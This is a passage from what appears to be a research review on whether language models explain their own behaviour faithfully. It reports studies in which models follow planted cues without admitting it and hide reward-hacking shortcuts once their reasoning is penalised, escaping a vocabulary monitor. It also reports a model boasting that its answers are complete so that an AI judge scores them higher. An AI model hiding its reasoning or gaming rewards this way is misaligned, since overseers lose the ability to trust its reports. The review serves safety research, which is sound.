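An earlier method, verbalisation fine-tuning, trains on similar admissions without a simulator or negative examples. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) collected cases in which a cue had changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but its reasoning did not mention the cue's influence. They had Claude 4 Sonnet edit the reasoning Llama had written when the cue was absent from the prompt, so that it acknowledged the cue and ended at the cued answer. They then trained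 Llama on the edited texts by ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

In one of these texts, the question is whether a state law against buying from companies that trade with Cuba is constitutional, and the cue is the model's own supposed earlier answer. According to the edited reasoning, this earlier answer leads the model to consider whether the law might complement federal policy. The researchers knew that the cue had changed the answer, but not how, so Claude had to make that part up. A model that rewrites its own reasoning in Counterfactual Simulation Training has to do the same. Both methods can teach a model to name a factor it had left out, but the steps between that factor and the answer may still be made up.

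Turpin and colleagues then put the models through reinforcement learning with a flawed reward that favoured the wrong answer whenever a cue pointed to it. Chen and colleagues had already found that rewarding answers alone soon stops making models more open about hints. These are the results for five cues that had not appeared in the fine-tuning:

| Training before reinforcement learning | Admits the cue's influence, before | Admits it, after | Responses that follow the cue without admitting it, after |
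|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Trained to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |

All three models ended up following the cues at least 99% of the time, so the training made the cheating visible but did not stop it. Training a model to ignore cues backfired, because during reinforcement learning it started following them again without admitting it.

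The 94% is a flawed measure of self-knowledge because, by the end of reinforcement learning, the cue decided almost every answer to a question that contained one. The model could have said the cue influenced it every time and nearly always been right. The 43% before reinforcement learning is stronger evidence of self-knowledge, since cues then influenced far fewer answers.

Hase and Potts compared their method directly with verbalisation fine-tuning. Their method raised the simulator's score by 27 points, and verbalisation fine-tuning raised it by 5. However, Turpin and colleagues designed verbalisation fine-tuning as preparation for reinforcement learning, and much of its benefit appeared only after the reinforcement learning.

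### Explanations taken from experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, kept the ordinary token-level loss and changed where the reference explanations come from. They first ran experiments on a model, then fine-tuned a copy of it to describe the results. There were three kinds of question:

- What does a given pattern of internal activity respond to? For a pattern that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
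- What would the model say if part of its internal activity came from a different prompt? For "Paris is the capital of", the researchers might substitute activity from "Rome is the capital of".
- What would the model answer without the hint at the end of the question?

For the last two, the table shows how often the prediction had the right content:

| Who predicts Qwen3-8B's answer | Internal activity replaced | Hint removed |
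|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 18.8% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 71.0% | 90.6% |

The untrained model rarely predicted that removing the hint would change its answer. When removing the hint did change the answer, the model predicted the new one correctly only 10.3% of the time. A modest amount of training, on tens of thousands of examples, corrected most of these errors.

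So the token-level loss can teach a model to describe itself accurately if the references record what the model does. But each reference answers a question about one named factor. To use such a model on the factory file, the manager would already have to suspect that the stuck valve mattered, so that he could ask what the model would conclude without it.

Li and colleagues interpret Qwen's lead over Llama as a sign of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own workings that other models lack. For internal patterns, some of the advantage may come from compatibility, because the researchers insert the pattern directly into the explaining model, which can process it more easily if its own activity has a similar format. After they trained a converter between the two formats, a 70-billion-parameter Llama's score for describing a smaller Llama's patterns rose from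 63.9 to 74.1, close to the 76.2 the smaller model scored on its own patterns. Compatibility does not explain the hint results, because those tests involved no internal activity to convert.

### Tests on realistic prompts

The August 2026 study *Would this change your answer?* ran these experiments on ordinary requests, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, instead of prompts with planted hints. The researchers sampled 30 responses to each prompt and had Claude Opus look for odd behaviour. Claude Opus then ran 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and measuring whether the behaviour changed.

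In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". Gemma's explanation gave the function's range for the inputs 10 and 2 as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. The parameter names caused this mistake. It appeared in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, and in 1 of 30 after the investigators renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

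The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train two Qwen models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 397 billion. Each model read its own response and a proposed edit, then answered yes or no to whether the edit would change its behaviour. Both improved substantially on new cases, on prompts from a different source, and on planted hints, which neither had trained on. The training transferred much more broadly than in the earlier studies. The trained models roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which predicted the same outcomes from the written conversation alone.

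Training on open-ended explanations went less well. The larger Qwen became better at attributing its answer to a planted cue (from 59% to 68%), but the smaller one did not improve. On new cases, the explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, many of them wrong.

Omissions occur when the model has to find the factor itself, as it does in an open-ended explanation but not when answering a yes-or-no question that already names it. The researchers warn that many of the explanations Claude wrote for the training data were probably partly wrong or lacked important causes. They treated only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth.

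The study also found no sign that the models had privileged access to their own behaviour. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen and a Llama of the same size on records of each other's behaviour, each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. The trained models may therefore have learned their own habits from the records, as another model could, rather than how to report what happened inside them on a particular occasion.

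Claude Opus 4.8 also predicted the effects of edits no better when it could use natural language autoencoders or two other tools that read internal activity. The autoencoders' descriptions often included both the decisive feature of the prompt and the behaviour it caused, but explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. In the terms used earlier for causal chains, the descriptions had high event recall but almost zero link recall.

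### When training penalises the text

All these methods check an explanation against the model's behaviour. Training that scores only the text can make the text less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

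*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions reflect how many the model took, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Someone who monitored only the vocabulary would have concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the penalty was not applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This supports the view that the penalty caused the omissions, though the evidence comes from a small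 run that was not part of any production model's training.

Rewarding explanations for looking complete could fail in a similar way. This is an inference, because Google's run penalized admissions and did not reward completeness. But in both cases the model can improve its score by changing the text without changing what the text is supposed to report. Google's model could avoid the penalty by leaving out the telltale words. A model rewarded for apparent completeness could add sentences that resemble causal steps, such as "The budget cut reduced maintenance, components deteriorated, conditions in the tank worsened, and it leaked." This explanation has no visible gap even though it omits the valve.

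*Vero* (2026), which trained models to reason about images, observed a crude form of reward hacking. When a language model judged the responses, the model in training began to write that its answers were exhaustive and satisfied all the requirements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward hacking persists even when training supervises individual steps.

The *Vero* researchers solved their problem by giving the judge stricter instructions to penalise boasts about completeness. Those are easy for a judge to spot, but an invented step is harder because "components deteriorated" reads like any other cause. The judge would need the incident file to detect that this cause was given in place of the stuck valve.
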